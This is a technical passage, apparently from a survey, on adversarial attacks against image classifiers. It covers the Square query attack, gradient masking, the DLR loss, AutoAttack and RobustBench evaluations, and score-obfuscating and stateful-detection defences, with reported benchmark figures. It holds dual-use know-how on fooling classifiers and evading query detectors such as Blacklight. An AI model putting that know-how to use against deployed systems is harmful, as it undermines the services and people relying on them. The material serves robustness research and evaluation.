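The only setting apart from the budget and the query limit is p, the share of the picture that the first squares cover. For a picture w pixels wide, the side of the square is √(p·w²), rounded to the nearest whole number. The attack halves p at fixed points. With w = 224, p = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the sizes are:

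| From iteration | Share of the picture | Side in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Shrinking the squares serves the same purpose as reducing the step size in a gradient attack. Large squares help at first because they change the scores a lot. Once the perturbation is fairly good, another large square would probably undo more progress than it makes, and only small corrections still help.

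The schedule stretches or shrinks in proportion to the query limit, so stopping a long run early is not equivalent to making a short one. At query 100, for example, the squares are 25 pixels wide in a run limited to 10,000 queries but 13 pixels wide in a run limited to 1,000.

Published code differs slightly from this description. The PyTorch attack library torchattacks halves p a ninth time, at iteration 500, so the last squares are 2 pixels wide. In 2022, Wang also took these nine points as the standard schedule and compared it with two alternatives. Halving p much earlier raised the average number of queries on an Inception v3 network from 218 to 272. A milder change raised the Inception v3 average to 236 but lowered the ResNet-50 average from 78 to 74. The exact schedule seems to matter little, probably because the attack usually succeeds long before the later stages.

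The initial p is more likely to differ between studies. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 0.05 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet but 0.3 or 0.8 on smaller pictures, while torchattacks defaults to 0.8 and 5,000 queries. On a 224-pixel picture, p = 0.8 gives a first square 200 pixels wide. The attack tolerates a wide range of values. On ResNet-50, every value tested from 0.0125 to 0.4 gave a 100% success rate, and the attack needed fewer than 140 queries on average, with a median below 20.

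### Why squares and equal signs

The argument for squares comes from the first layer of a convolutional network, which slides small filters, often 3×3 pixels, over the picture and computes a weighted sum of the values under the filter at each position. A perturbation can change this sum by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and reaches that limit only if it changes every pixel under the filter. An attacker who does not know the weights should therefore choose a shape that contains as many complete filter positions as possible.

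For an a×b rectangle and an s×s filter, the number of complete positions is

(a − s + 1)(b − s + 1)

A 3×3 filter fits entirely inside a 6×6 square at 16 positions, a 4×9 rectangle at 14 and a 3×12 rectangle at 10, though all three shapes have 36 pixels. It doesn't fit inside a 2×18 strip, and it usually doesn't fit inside a set of 36 scattered pixels either. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that no shape with the same number of pixels contains more filter positions than a square, or than the shape closest to a square when that number is not a square number.

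This is a reason to expect squares to work, but the argument is incomplete. Reaching the limit also requires the sign of each change to match the sign of the filter's weight, and the attack gives all pixels in a channel the same sign. A filter that detects edges may have weights that add up to zero, in which case a uniformly coloured square changes its output only along the square's border. The argument also covers only the first layer of the network.

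Equal signs have a separate justification. The gradient tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels, which is also why Bandits uses tiles. Suppose the loss has the same slope g along every coordinate of one channel inside an h×h square. Before clipping, an update with a single sign changes the loss by 2εh²g. If each coordinate has its own random sign, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only about 2εhg. For a square 50 pixels wide, the single sign therefore has about 50 times the effect. If the sign is wrong, the attack discards the square and has lost one query.

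### What the convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove convergence for a variant of the Square attack in which every coordinate inside the square has its own random sign. The proof does not cover the attack as used. With suitably small steps, the variant reaches points where the expected size of the gradient is as close to zero as desired. The bound on this size shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

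The proof requires the random updates to overlap, on average, with every direction of the gradient. Squares with one sign per channel don't meet this condition. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel like a checkerboard, any 2×2 square covers two of each, and their effects cancel. No 2×2 update can make progress to first order, even though the gradient is far from zero. If each pixel's sign is drawn independently, some updates match the pattern.

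Even for the variant, the theorem applies to a simpler problem than the real attack does. It assumes a smooth loss, which excludes networks with ReLU units, and a search without box constraints. It also guarantees only a point where the loss is nearly flat, which need not be an adversarial example. The evidence for the attack itself is therefore experimental.

### Which parts of the design matter

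In an ablation study, researchers change or remove one part of a method at a time to measure its contribution. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an ordinary ResNet-50, at ε = 0.05 and with a limit of 10,000 queries. Every version succeeded on all the pictures that the network had classified correctly, so the versions differ only in the number of queries:

| Shape of the update | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
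|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | one per coordinate | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | one per coordinate | random signs | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per coordinate | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
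| Square | one per channel | random signs | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The average falls from 401 queries in the first row to 73 in the last. Gathering the changed pixels into a square accounts for most of this drop, reducing the average to 153 on its own. Using one sign per channel reduces the number of queries by 15% when the pixels are scattered but by 52% when they form a square. This fits the argument about equal signs, which depends on the pixels being neighbours. The convergence proof covers the variant in the fourth row, which needs about twice as many queries as the final design.

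Keeping the changed pixels together matters more than the exact shape they form. Rectangles with random side lengths and the same average area as the squares need 93 queries, compared with 73 for the squares.

Vertical stripes have the clearest effect on easy pictures, where they reduce the median from 26 queries to 11. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose them because they found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to them. Vertical stripes also took ten fewer queries on average than horizontal ones. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since ten runs of the final design with different random seeds averaged 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2.

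Wang tried painting several squares in each step, by analogy with training on batches of images. On Inception v3, the average number of queries rose from 218 with one square to 253 with four and 431 with sixteen, and the failure rate did not improve. This is probably because the attack has to accept or reject all the squares together, so one harmful square can cancel the benefit of a good one.

### Query counts on ImageNet

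For their main comparison, Andriushchenko and colleagues kept the same budget and query limit and attacked three ordinary networks:

| Measure and network | Square | SignHunter | Bandits | Parsimonious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average queries, Inception v3 | 197 | 471 | 957 | 722 |
| Average queries, ResNet-50 | 73 | 129 | 727 | – |
| Average queries, VGG-16 | 31 | 95 | 394 | – |
| Median queries, Inception v3 | 24 | 95 | 218 | 237 |
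| Median queries, ResNet-50 | 11 | 39 | 136 | – |
| Median queries, VGG-16 | 1 | 43 | 36 | – |
| Failure rate, Inception v3 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Failure rate, ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.4% | – |
| Failure rate, VGG-16 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% | – |

SignHunter, the closest competitor by average queries, needed 1.8 to 3 times as many as the Square attack. The query counts include only successful attacks, which is slightly unfair to the Square attack because its average includes hard pictures on which the others failed. The median of 1 query on VGG-16 means the striped starting image alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures.

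The figures for Bandits are better than those in the original Bandits paper. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a fault in the original code, which selected the test images by running the network without standardising its inputs. Correcting the fault lowered the failure rate on VGG-16 from 8.4% to 2.0%. In Wang's rerun, the Square attack averaged 217, 78 and 31 queries on the three networks, close to the original results.

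These low query counts depend on the large budget of 0.05, and Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations of this size are visible. With a budget of 4/255, the attack still succeeded on 99.7% of the ResNet-50 pictures, but the average rose from 73 queries to 652 and the median from 11 to 213. On Inception v3, the failure rate rose from 0.3% to 5.4% and the average rose to 1,013 queries.

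### Targeted attacks

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy loss for the target class, which takes all the classes into account at once. They found that a more obvious loss, the highest logit of any other class minus the logit of the target class, wastes queries, especially with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They suspect this is because the leading rival class keeps changing. One square might lower the logit of "sled dog", and the next might lower that of "wolf" but let "sled dog" rise again, so the changes tend to cancel. The targeted attack also starts with smaller squares, at p = 0.01.

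On Inception v3, with random target classes, ε = 0.05 and up to 100,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded on every picture and averaged 4,584 queries, about 23 times as many as the untargeted version. The Parsimonious attack also succeeded on every picture but averaged 7,184 queries, while Bandits averaged 25,341 and failed on 7.5% of the pictures. In targeted mode, torchattacks still uses the margin loss by default, so a user can easily miss the change of loss, and targeted results from the default settings may understate what the attack can do.

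### The L2 version

Under an L2 bound, the attack has to reduce the perturbation in one place to make a large change in another. At each step it picks two square windows at random, sets the perturbation in one to zero, and uses the L2 norm this frees to add a new pattern in the other. It also uses any norm left over after clipping to the valid range. The new pattern has two peaks of opposite sign, one in each half of the window, and fades away from them. It replaces the flat colour of the L-infinity version because successful L2 perturbations tend to concentrate large changes in a few places. The attack starts from a 5×5 grid of such patterns and accepts changes by the same rule as the L-infinity version.

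At an L2 budget of 5, the Square attack failed on 7.1%, 0.7% and 0.8% of pictures for the three ImageNet networks, compared with 9.8%, 6.8% and 10.2% for Bandits. On pictures where Bandits, SimBA and the Square attack all succeeded, the Square attack needed about half as many queries as SimBA. In targeted L2 attacks, however, the Square attack failed on more pictures (33.5%) than Bandits (24.5%) or SimBA (25.5%).

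### Vision transformers

The argument for squares depends on filters that slide over every position in the picture. Dilated convolutions provide a first test of it because they leave gaps between the pixels they combine, so a compact square fits them less well. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on three networks with dilated convolutions at ε = 0.05. It always succeeded, averaging 48 to 86 queries, about the same as for ordinary convolutional networks.

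Vision transformers fit the assumption even less well. They cut the picture into a fixed grid of patches, often 16×16 pixels, convert each patch into a list of numbers, and combine information from all the patches using a mechanism called attention. A square 50 pixels wide covers between four and nine complete patches, depending on its position, and one 13 pixels wide covers none. Counting filter positions is therefore little help in finding the best shape. The argument for equal signs may apply better, since it depends only on the gradient being similar at neighbouring pixels.

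*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) compared transformers, convolutional networks and hybrids of the two under several attacks, including the Square attack with 300 iterations at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. It concluded that transformers and hybrids were more robust overall, though not in every case. Under L-infinity PGD, for example, the smallest transformer resisted best, but the convolutional ResNets did better than the medium-sized transformer.

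In *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023) found almost no difference between architectures for the Square attack. With 100 iterations at ε = 0.03, the attack failed on 0.0% of pictures for ResNet-18, 0.7% for ResNet-50, 0.9% for a very small transformer and 1.2% for a small one. These success rates look high for so few iterations, since Andriushchenko and colleagues, at about half that ε, needed more than 200 queries for half of their ResNet-50 pictures. The comparison between architectures is probably more reliable than the absolute figures, because all the models faced the same attack. It suggests that the attack does not depend on convolution, even though convolution inspired its design.

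### Random outputs as a defence

The attack is more sensitive to randomness than to architecture because one lucky score can mislead it, as can happen in other searches over corners. Gu and colleagues exploited this by swapping the positions of a few randomly chosen patches in a transformer at every query. On the small transformer, this raised the attack's failure rate from 1.2% to 92.6%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 81.4%. Adding a little random noise to the input instead raised the failure rate to 72.0%.

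These results hold for an attacker who stops after 100 iterations and takes every score at face value. An attacker could instead average the scores over repeated queries. Gu and colleagues argue that this would take too many queries to be practical. Their argument does not show that the model is robust, because the adversarial examples are still within the L-infinity bound and the defence only makes them harder to find through score queries.

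*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) randomizes only the output by multiplying the logits by a random factor. A positive factor changes the size of the margin but not the predicted label. If a square leaves the true margin at 1 and the factor is 0.5, the margin appears to fall to 0.5 even though the square made no progress. The paper still describes the Square attack as very powerful and query-efficient, seven years after the attack was published. It leaves out label-only attacks because they usually need thousands of queries, though DPAttack has since narrowed the gap in query counts on undefended networks.

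### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent optimisers have not clearly replaced the Square attack within the L-infinity box. The most detailed comparison is by Roith and colleagues, whose consensus-based optimisation moves a group of candidate images towards their weighted average. They first gave each candidate 50 squares with fixed random colours and used the method to adjust the squares' sizes and positions. At ε = 0.05, this failed on 20.9% of pictures for Inception v3 and 9.5% for ResNet-50. They then replaced the fixed set with random squares added to each candidate during the search, using the Square attack's rule for their size. The failure rates fell to 1.2% and zero, with averages of 227 and 96 queries. The Square attack's published averages are lower, at 197 and 73.

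Most of the improvement thus came from borrowing the Square attack's random changes. The group also helped somewhat, because the attack needed more queries when Roith and colleagues removed the pull towards the average and let each candidate move independently. But averaging suits this search space badly. If one candidate has +ε at a coordinate and another has −ε, their average is zero, and the perturbation no longer uses its full budget. In a small test, the average became a stronger attack as the best candidate received more of the weight. Giving that candidate all the weight would mean keeping only the best image found so far, as the Square attack does.

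The gap is wider for targeted attacks. On Inception v3, consensus-based optimisation with coarse perturbations enlarged to the size of the picture took 14,478 queries on average and failed on 3.5% of the pictures. Under the same budget and query limit, the Square attack took 4,584 queries on average and had no failures. The two performed almost equally on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. With a million queries per picture each, consensus-based optimisation lowered accuracy to 88.53% and the Square attack to 88.25%.

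Other successors have goals other than success within a fixed bound. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) introduces GS-PowerHP, a general-purpose gradient-free optimiser, and compares it with the Square attack on 100 selected pictures from each of three datasets. The Square attack succeeded on every picture. GS-PowerHP matched it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with much smaller perturbations, but succeeded less often on ImageNet. The perturbations differ in size partly because the Square attack uses nearly the whole budget from the first query and stops at the first wrong label, without trying to shrink the perturbation.

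*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) moves the Square attack's search from pixels to the latent space of a diffusion model, an image generator that works from a compressed description of the picture. Changing that description alters shapes and textures without adding visible squares. The method also drops the L-infinity bound. The paper reports signal-to-noise ratios of at most 23.2 decibels for its latent attacks, which corresponds to a typical change of at least 17 levels out of 255, about twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget and four times the usual ImageNet budget. Success rates and query counts from such attacks are therefore not comparable with those of the Square attack at a fixed ε.

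## When gradients mislead, and why different attacks are run together

PGD and Auto-PGD follow the input gradient, so they can miss adversarial examples inside the L-infinity box around a picture when that gradient is zero, noisy or misleading. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Many defences have caused it by accident, and developers who tested them only with PGD reported robustness that the models did not have. The Square attack needs no gradient, but it is weaker than PGD on many models without this problem. Evaluators therefore run several attacks on each picture and count the model as fooled on that picture if any of them succeeds.

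### How confidence hides the gradient

A classifier can mask its gradient just by being very confident. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, where the sum is over the wrong classes. The coefficient 1 − p_y is the total probability of the wrong classes, and each p_i is the probability of one of them. When the true class has nearly all the probability, these coefficients are close to zero, and so is every term in the gradient.

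Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant can produce this state without changing any decision, because the largest logit stays the largest. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and truck, the probability of "dog" is 0.24. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces it to 0.000045, and multiplying them by 200 reduces it to about 10^−87, but the label is "cat" in all three cases.

FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so a small gradient alone would not stop them. They fail here because of rounding. Standard 32-bit arithmetic has no positive number below about 10^−45, so the software stores the last probability as zero and the probability of "cat" as exactly 1. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, and the attacks do not change the picture.

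Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network by Matan Atzmon and colleagues. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left the unscaled network with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its 81.30% on unaltered pictures. Other attacks reduced its accuracy to about 40%.

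### A loss that ignores scale

An attacker could divide the logits by a constant first, but the right constant differs from model to model. Carlini and Wagner's loss is the Square attack's margin with the sign reversed. It avoids the softmax, so its gradient does not shrink as confidence grows. The loss still scales with the logits, however, so multiplying them by an extreme factor could in principle cause masking here too.

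The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the factor altogether. If z_(1), z_(2) and z_(3) are the three largest logits in descending order, it is

DLR = −( z_y − max z_i ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) ) (maximum over the wrong classes i)

Multiplying every logit by α doesn't change the DLR loss, because α cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either, because both are differences between logits. The cat picture has a DLR loss of −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and multiplying its logits by 200 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5. Because this rescaling leaves the loss unchanged at every point of the box, it leaves the gradient unchanged too. For the altered picture with logits 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.3/1.4 ≈ 0.21, and the positive sign means that the predicted label is wrong.

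The targeted version for a class t replaces the numerator with z_y − z_t and the denominator with z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2. The denominator has to change because t may be the third-ranked class. In that case, the old denominator would make the loss equal −1 for any picture still classified correctly, so its gradient would be zero.

In Croce and Hein's comparison on 43 models, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 49.46% with Carlini and Wagner's loss, about a point more than with DLR. But on individual models, Carlini and Wagner's loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better.

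### Rounding, randomness and jagged surfaces

Some networks contain a step with no useful gradient. The output of a rounding function, for example, stays constant until the input crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) gives this as the reason gradients vanish or become chaotic in heavily quantised networks, which use low-precision numbers. An attacker can instead make the adversarial examples on the full-precision version, whose smooth gradients point in roughly the right direction. Another option is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forwards but replaces the problematic step with a smooth function when computing the gradient.

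If a network has random components, its gradient changes each time it is computed. Attackers usually respond with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages many gradients at the same point. Croce and Hein averaged 20 per step, and their attacks reduced the accuracy of one randomised, adversarially trained defence from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. They also changed the Square attack to accept a square only if it improved the average loss over 20 queries, but this was much less effective. On a randomised ensemble, the Square attack left 78.61% accuracy after 1,000 iterations, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 48.81%.

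A loss surface can also be deterministic but so jagged that the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. A defence called k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. A slight change to the picture can change which activations are kept, making the loss jump. The defence's developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced this to 32.34%, and the Square attack reduced it to 20.44%. The DLR loss ignores scale, but that does not remove the jumps.

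### Where the Square attack finds what PGD misses

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the Square attack on two defences that other researchers had already broken with a lot of computation. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to randomly paired pictures, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. On an MNIST network with clean logit pairing at ε = 0.3, one run of PGD left 62.4% robust accuracy, which would suggest a fairly good defence, but 10,000 restarts reduced it to 4.1%. The Square attack reduced it to 6.1% in a single run of up to 20,000 queries. On the MNIST network with logit squeezing, the Square attack left 2.6% robust accuracy, compared with 5.0% for PGD with 10,000 restarts.

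Avoiding gradients helped some query attacks more than others. On the network trained with clean logit pairing, accuracy was 62.1% under SignHunter and 33.3% under Bandits. Bandits estimates a gradient from scores, so a misleading loss surface can also throw it off.

The clearest case is the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. They trained it against L-infinity perturbations, but Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under an L2 bound, where PGD suffers from gradient masking:

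| L2 budget | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 restarts | PGD, 100 restarts | Bandits | SignHunter | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 80.1% | 95.9% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 12.5% | 93.8% | 0.6% |

The large gains from restarts are a warning sign. In Mądry and colleagues' L-infinity tests, twenty restarts lowered this network's accuracy by less than three points. Under the L2 bound, many runs evidently stop where the gradient is useless, and each restart gives the attack another chance to avoid such places. SignHunter instead fails because it searches only the corners of an L-infinity box small enough to fit inside the L2 ball, so at a budget of 2.5 it can change each pixel by only 0.09.

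### The four parts of AutoAttack

No single attack handles every kind of masking, so Croce and Hein combined four in AutoAttack and fixed all their settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original picture.
- The targeted version of FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), with 100 steps towards each of the same nine classes. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It approximates the boundary between two classes as flat, using the gradients of the logits instead of a loss.
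- The Square attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

Targeting nine classes in turn usually lowers a model's accuracy more than running an untargeted attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD reduced accuracy further than five untargeted restarts on 35 of 36 models, and by more than 12 percentage points further on one of them.

The test on more than 50 published models shows how differently the four parts can behave. These are the robust accuracies on five of the networks, including one trained by a method called bilateral adversarial training:

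| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
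| Bilateral, CIFAR-10 | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |

FAB did not fool k-Winners-Take-All on any picture, while the Square attack fooled it more often than any gradient attack did. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, whose gradients are informative, the Square attack was almost nine points weaker than Auto-PGD. The Square attack was the strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST models. A model's accuracy against all the attacks together is often lower than its accuracy against the strongest single attack, because different attacks succeed on different pictures.

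Auto-PGD with DLR was the most dependable part of AutoAttack. It came within 12 points of the best attack on every model, while the largest shortfalls were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of all but one of the 49 deterministic models, and on that model it came within 0.03 points of an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation.

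Researchers often treat a weak result from a query attack as evidence against masking, because access to gradients should normally make an attack stronger. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) applies this reasoning to a malware detector. The Square attack succeeded on 24.3% of samples and gradient attacks on 31.2% to 37.2%, which the paper takes as a sign of genuine robustness. The bilateral network in the table shows that this comparison is not enough. The Square attack was also weaker than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on that network, as expected without masking, but the true robust accuracy was at most half of what either attack indicated.

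### The RobustBench leaders and adapted attacks

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, from September 2026, calls it the standard tool of RobustBench. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and contain no optimisation loop when they classify a picture, because defences without these properties often only make gradient attacks harder, unless they come with a proof. They also invite other researchers to submit adapted attacks, each designed for a particular defence, and list the lowest known accuracy for each model.

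These submissions have changed which models rank first on RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, a MeanSparse model has the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but an adapted attack lowers it to 73.10%. RobustBench therefore ranks it second, behind a WideResNet with 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, another MeanSparse model has the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 44.78%, but RobustBench also ranks it second, with 42.25%.

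MeanSparse is an addition to a network that developers have already trained adversarially. It suppresses small variations of the internal features around their average, which leaves flat stretches with no slope. The adapted attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA. Another addition, a block based on differential equations (a neural ODE), gave way when attackers ran Auto-PGD on the network underneath and transferred the results. The leaderboard also lists the networks on which both additions were built, which allows a revealing comparison:

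| Addition | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, AutoAttack showed a gain and the adapted attack showed a small loss. AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable, but they can't be tailored to a new source of masking. For k-Winners-Take-All, 30 restarts of the Square attack and one of Auto-PGD lowered the figure from 18.50% to 7.40%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence, and these results support that description.

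### Criticisms of the standard

*FastAT Benchmark* criticizes the leaderboard because its entries differ in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic images, so a higher rank does not show that the training method is better. The leading CIFAR-10 model, for example, used 300 million synthetic images. The paper also cites evidence that synthetic datasets this large can make robustness estimates too optimistic.

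*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) rejects AutoAttack as its main test because it reduces nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which leaves little to compare. The study uses FGSM and PGD instead. It also cites complaints that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. The low accuracies are correct, since those models do have adversarial examples near almost every picture. Running AutoAttack with a smaller ε would separate the models without going back to attacks that gradient masking can defeat. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, runs AutoAttack at several values of ε.

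The software is another source of error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that inconsistencies between tests can severely distort results and create a false sense of security. To address this, it introduces AttackBench, which publicly ranks attack implementations by how well they expose a model's worst case. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* also warns that measured robustness is particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details.

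### A masked defence from 2026

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network samples a label from its predicted probabilities and receives a reward if the label is right. On CIFAR-10, this raised a small network's accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56%. The attack's L2 budget was 7.0, fourteen times RobustBench's, so the 56% is more likely to reflect a failing attack than a robust model.

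Zou and colleagues' own measurements support the same conclusion. Successive PGD gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the ordinary network and about −0.2 on the one trained by reinforcement learning. On the second network, each step therefore tended to undo part of the last, and the gradients were also much smaller. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network reduced the second network's accuracy to 8.29%, so it was still vulnerable to adversarial examples that PGD had not found.

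In a separate test with AutoAttack, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone removed nearly all of the advantage, leaving 16.71% for reinforcement learning and 15.42% for ordinary training. Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does not help against query attacks, because the Square attack column shows 11.96% and 11.6%. But AutoAttack's software normally passes only the surviving pictures to the next attack and prints a running total. The table's figures never rise from one attack to the next, so the Square column probably shows what remained after all four attacks.

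Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training worked better, leaving 32.41% accuracy at the end of the same sequence, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. This lead held under both kinds of attack, so some of it may be real robustness, although attacks designed for this combination could still reduce it.

### Defences that mislead query attacks

The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. A service can return scores that mislead the Square attack while the classifier behind them stays as vulnerable as before. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, compared several such defences on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, at ε = 0.05 and with a limit of 1,000 queries:

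| Defence | Success rate of the Square attack | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.38% | – |
| Random noise on the input | 80.52% | 1% |
| Random noise on the logits | 64.09% | 0.6% |
| Random logit scaling | 47.31% | 0% |
| AAA | 43.41% | 0.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 30.71% | 0% |

AAA alters the logits so that the loss appears to slope the wrong way. Gradient confusion, the new method, computes the true gradient of the margin, then looks for probabilities whose apparent gradient points as far from the true one as possible. It keeps the top label and limits the total change to the probabilities. In a trace of ten pictures under the Square attack, the apparent direction was off by an average of 25 to 28 degrees with gradient confusion, compared with 8 to 10 with AAA. For small steps in random directions, the share of changes that the attack wrongly keeps or discards is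 at least the angle divided by 180 degrees, which is about one in six at 28 degrees.

As a result, users get less accurate probabilities. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to an average of 0.58 per picture, compared with 0.33 for random logit scaling and 0.28 for AAA.

Attackers can adapt to these defences too. *Random Logit Scaling* introduced the Pendulum attack specifically against AAA. In Javeri and colleagues' test on an ImageNet transformer, Pendulum raised the Square attack's success rate against AAA from 26.74% to 40.53%. Averaging over ten queries gave a success rate of 36.19% against random logit scaling. Against gradient confusion, the unmodified Square attack reached 33.83%, higher than with averaging (24.04%) or Pendulum (30.12%). Gradient confusion is neither random nor AAA, so neither adaptation suits it, and these figures are weak evidence of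 how well an attacker who has studied gradient confusion would do.

Such an attacker has simpler options. Gradient confusion and random logit scaling never change the predicted label, so a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump gets the same answers as it would without the defence. Random scaling may also be weak because the ratio in the DLR loss cancels any positive factor, and an attacker can compute that ratio from the returned probabilities if these are given to enough digits. An attacker with access to the weights can run PGD on the original scores instead of the altered ones. The defence changes only the output and leaves the network itself as it was, and Croce and colleagues list an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 at 0.00% robust accuracy at 4/255.

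Other defences look for the runs of nearly identical pictures that most query attacks submit, without changing the model's answers. Blacklight stores a compact fingerprint of each query and raises an alarm when too many match. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes an alternative that flags accounts whose queries often lead the model to give its top two classes almost equal probabilities, as pictures near a decision boundary do. It also notes that harmless users can trigger similarity-based detectors, for example by submitting successive stills from a security camera.

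Liu and colleagues found that Blacklight caught nearly all the existing query attacks they tried, but adding random noise to their own DPAttack made its queries less alike and let it evade detection. Detection also offers little protection against an adversarial example made on a substitute model, because the attacker may need to submit only one image.

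## How the size of the perturbation is chosen

Robust accuracy and query counts both depend on the budget ε, but few papers derive the value they use. Researchers chose most of the standard values between 2014 and 2018 by judging what people could still see or read, and later papers kept them so that results could be compared. Tests with people have since shown that some of these budgets are large enough to change what a picture depicts.

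### Where the usual values came from

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore changes too small for an 8-bit file to record. This argument fits their example of a panda picture, which the ImageNet network GoogLeNet mistakes for a gibbon after pixel values change by about one level. It does not justify the larger bounds used today.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used ε = 0.25 for MNIST because the digits stay readable even when ink fades from 1 to 0.75 and blank paper darkens from 0 to 0.25. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and these became the usual values for the two datasets. They wanted the permitted images to look similar to the original, which is a reason to keep ε small but does not determine the exact values.

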